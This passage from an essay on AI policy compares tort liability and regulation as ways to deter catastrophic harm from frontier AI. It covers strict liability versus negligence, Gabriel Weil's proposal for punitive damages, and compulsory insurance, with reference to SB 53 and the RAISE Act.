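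Unlike job applicants whom a program silently rejects, victims of a catastrophe would know they had been harmed, but they might not know whom to sue. If a criminal used a chatbot to plan an attack, the evidence might be in the criminal's account with a company that nobody suspected. Several firms may also have been involved in the system, such as the model's developer, a company that adapted it and another that put it online. Smaller harms often go unchallenged because they are too small to justify a lawsuit, as was true of most Robodebt debts. Some harms, such as interference with an election, leave no individual with a loss to sue over.

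Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas inspectors also have to check companies that would never have harmed anybody. R Street disputes how cheap litigation is. It says that American tort costs grew by 7% a year between 2016 and 2022, and that 70 to 80 cents of each dollar go to lawyers and administration instead of victims. It expects the largest AI companies to absorb those costs while smaller rivals leave the market. It wants transparency rules scaled to risk, along with industry standards that courts could enforce.

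The concern about small companies is reasonable, since anyone can sue a firm of any size, while SB 53 exempts smaller developers from its main duties. But only a few companies build frontier models, so supervising them would not require a large agency. Either system would cost little to run compared with the harm a catastrophe could cause.

Shavell concluded that society often needs both liability and regulation. For catastrophic harm from frontier AI, his conditions favor regulation more than liability, mainly because no company could pay the damages.

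### Negligence, strict liability and punitive damages

Some scholars think judges could improve deterrence by changing liability rules. One option is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town.

Ramakrishnan mostly prefers negligence, because developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. Suppose a model earns its developer $1 billion, gives everyone else $20 billion of benefits and causes $2 billion of harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under strict liability the developer loses $1 billion and withdraws the model, and the public loses far more. Under negligence the developer does not pay for that harm and keeps selling the model, but the victims bear the loss. But Ramakrishnan considers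 liability alone inadequate, and writes that regulation before release is "urgently required".

Law professor Gabriel Weil takes the other side in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in 2027. He supports strict liability because negligence cases tend to examine particular precautions. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model safe, a court may find that the developer did everything a careful company could, without asking whether it should have built the model.

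Weil's more original proposal deals with companies that could not pay for a catastrophe. Because it would be too late to collect afterwards, he would have courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed the same danger. Suppose a certain kind of carelessness causes a thousand minor accidents for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. Each minor accident would then carry $5 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation for the actual loss. By the time a catastrophe became likely, the company would have paid such damages several times or changed its behaviour to avoid them.

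Weil's proposal is the best court-based answer to the problem of insolvency, but it faces two legal obstacles. American law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement. The awards would also far exceed the US Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times the compensation. For a minor accident that caused $100 million of harm, $5 billion would be fifty times the compensation. The Court has sometimes let juries consider harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused but did not. Applying that idea to a one-in-a-thousand chance would stretch it a long way, and a jury could not reliably estimate that chance. The method also fails if no smaller accident comes first, or if a company hides the ones that do.

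Compulsory insurance would deal with part of the same problem in advance. An insurer that had to cover a developer's accidents could charge a careless company more. However, insurers normally cap what they will pay, and nobody can yet price the worst risks. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations, setting up a special system of liability and mandatory insurance for the industry. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to carry such insurance.
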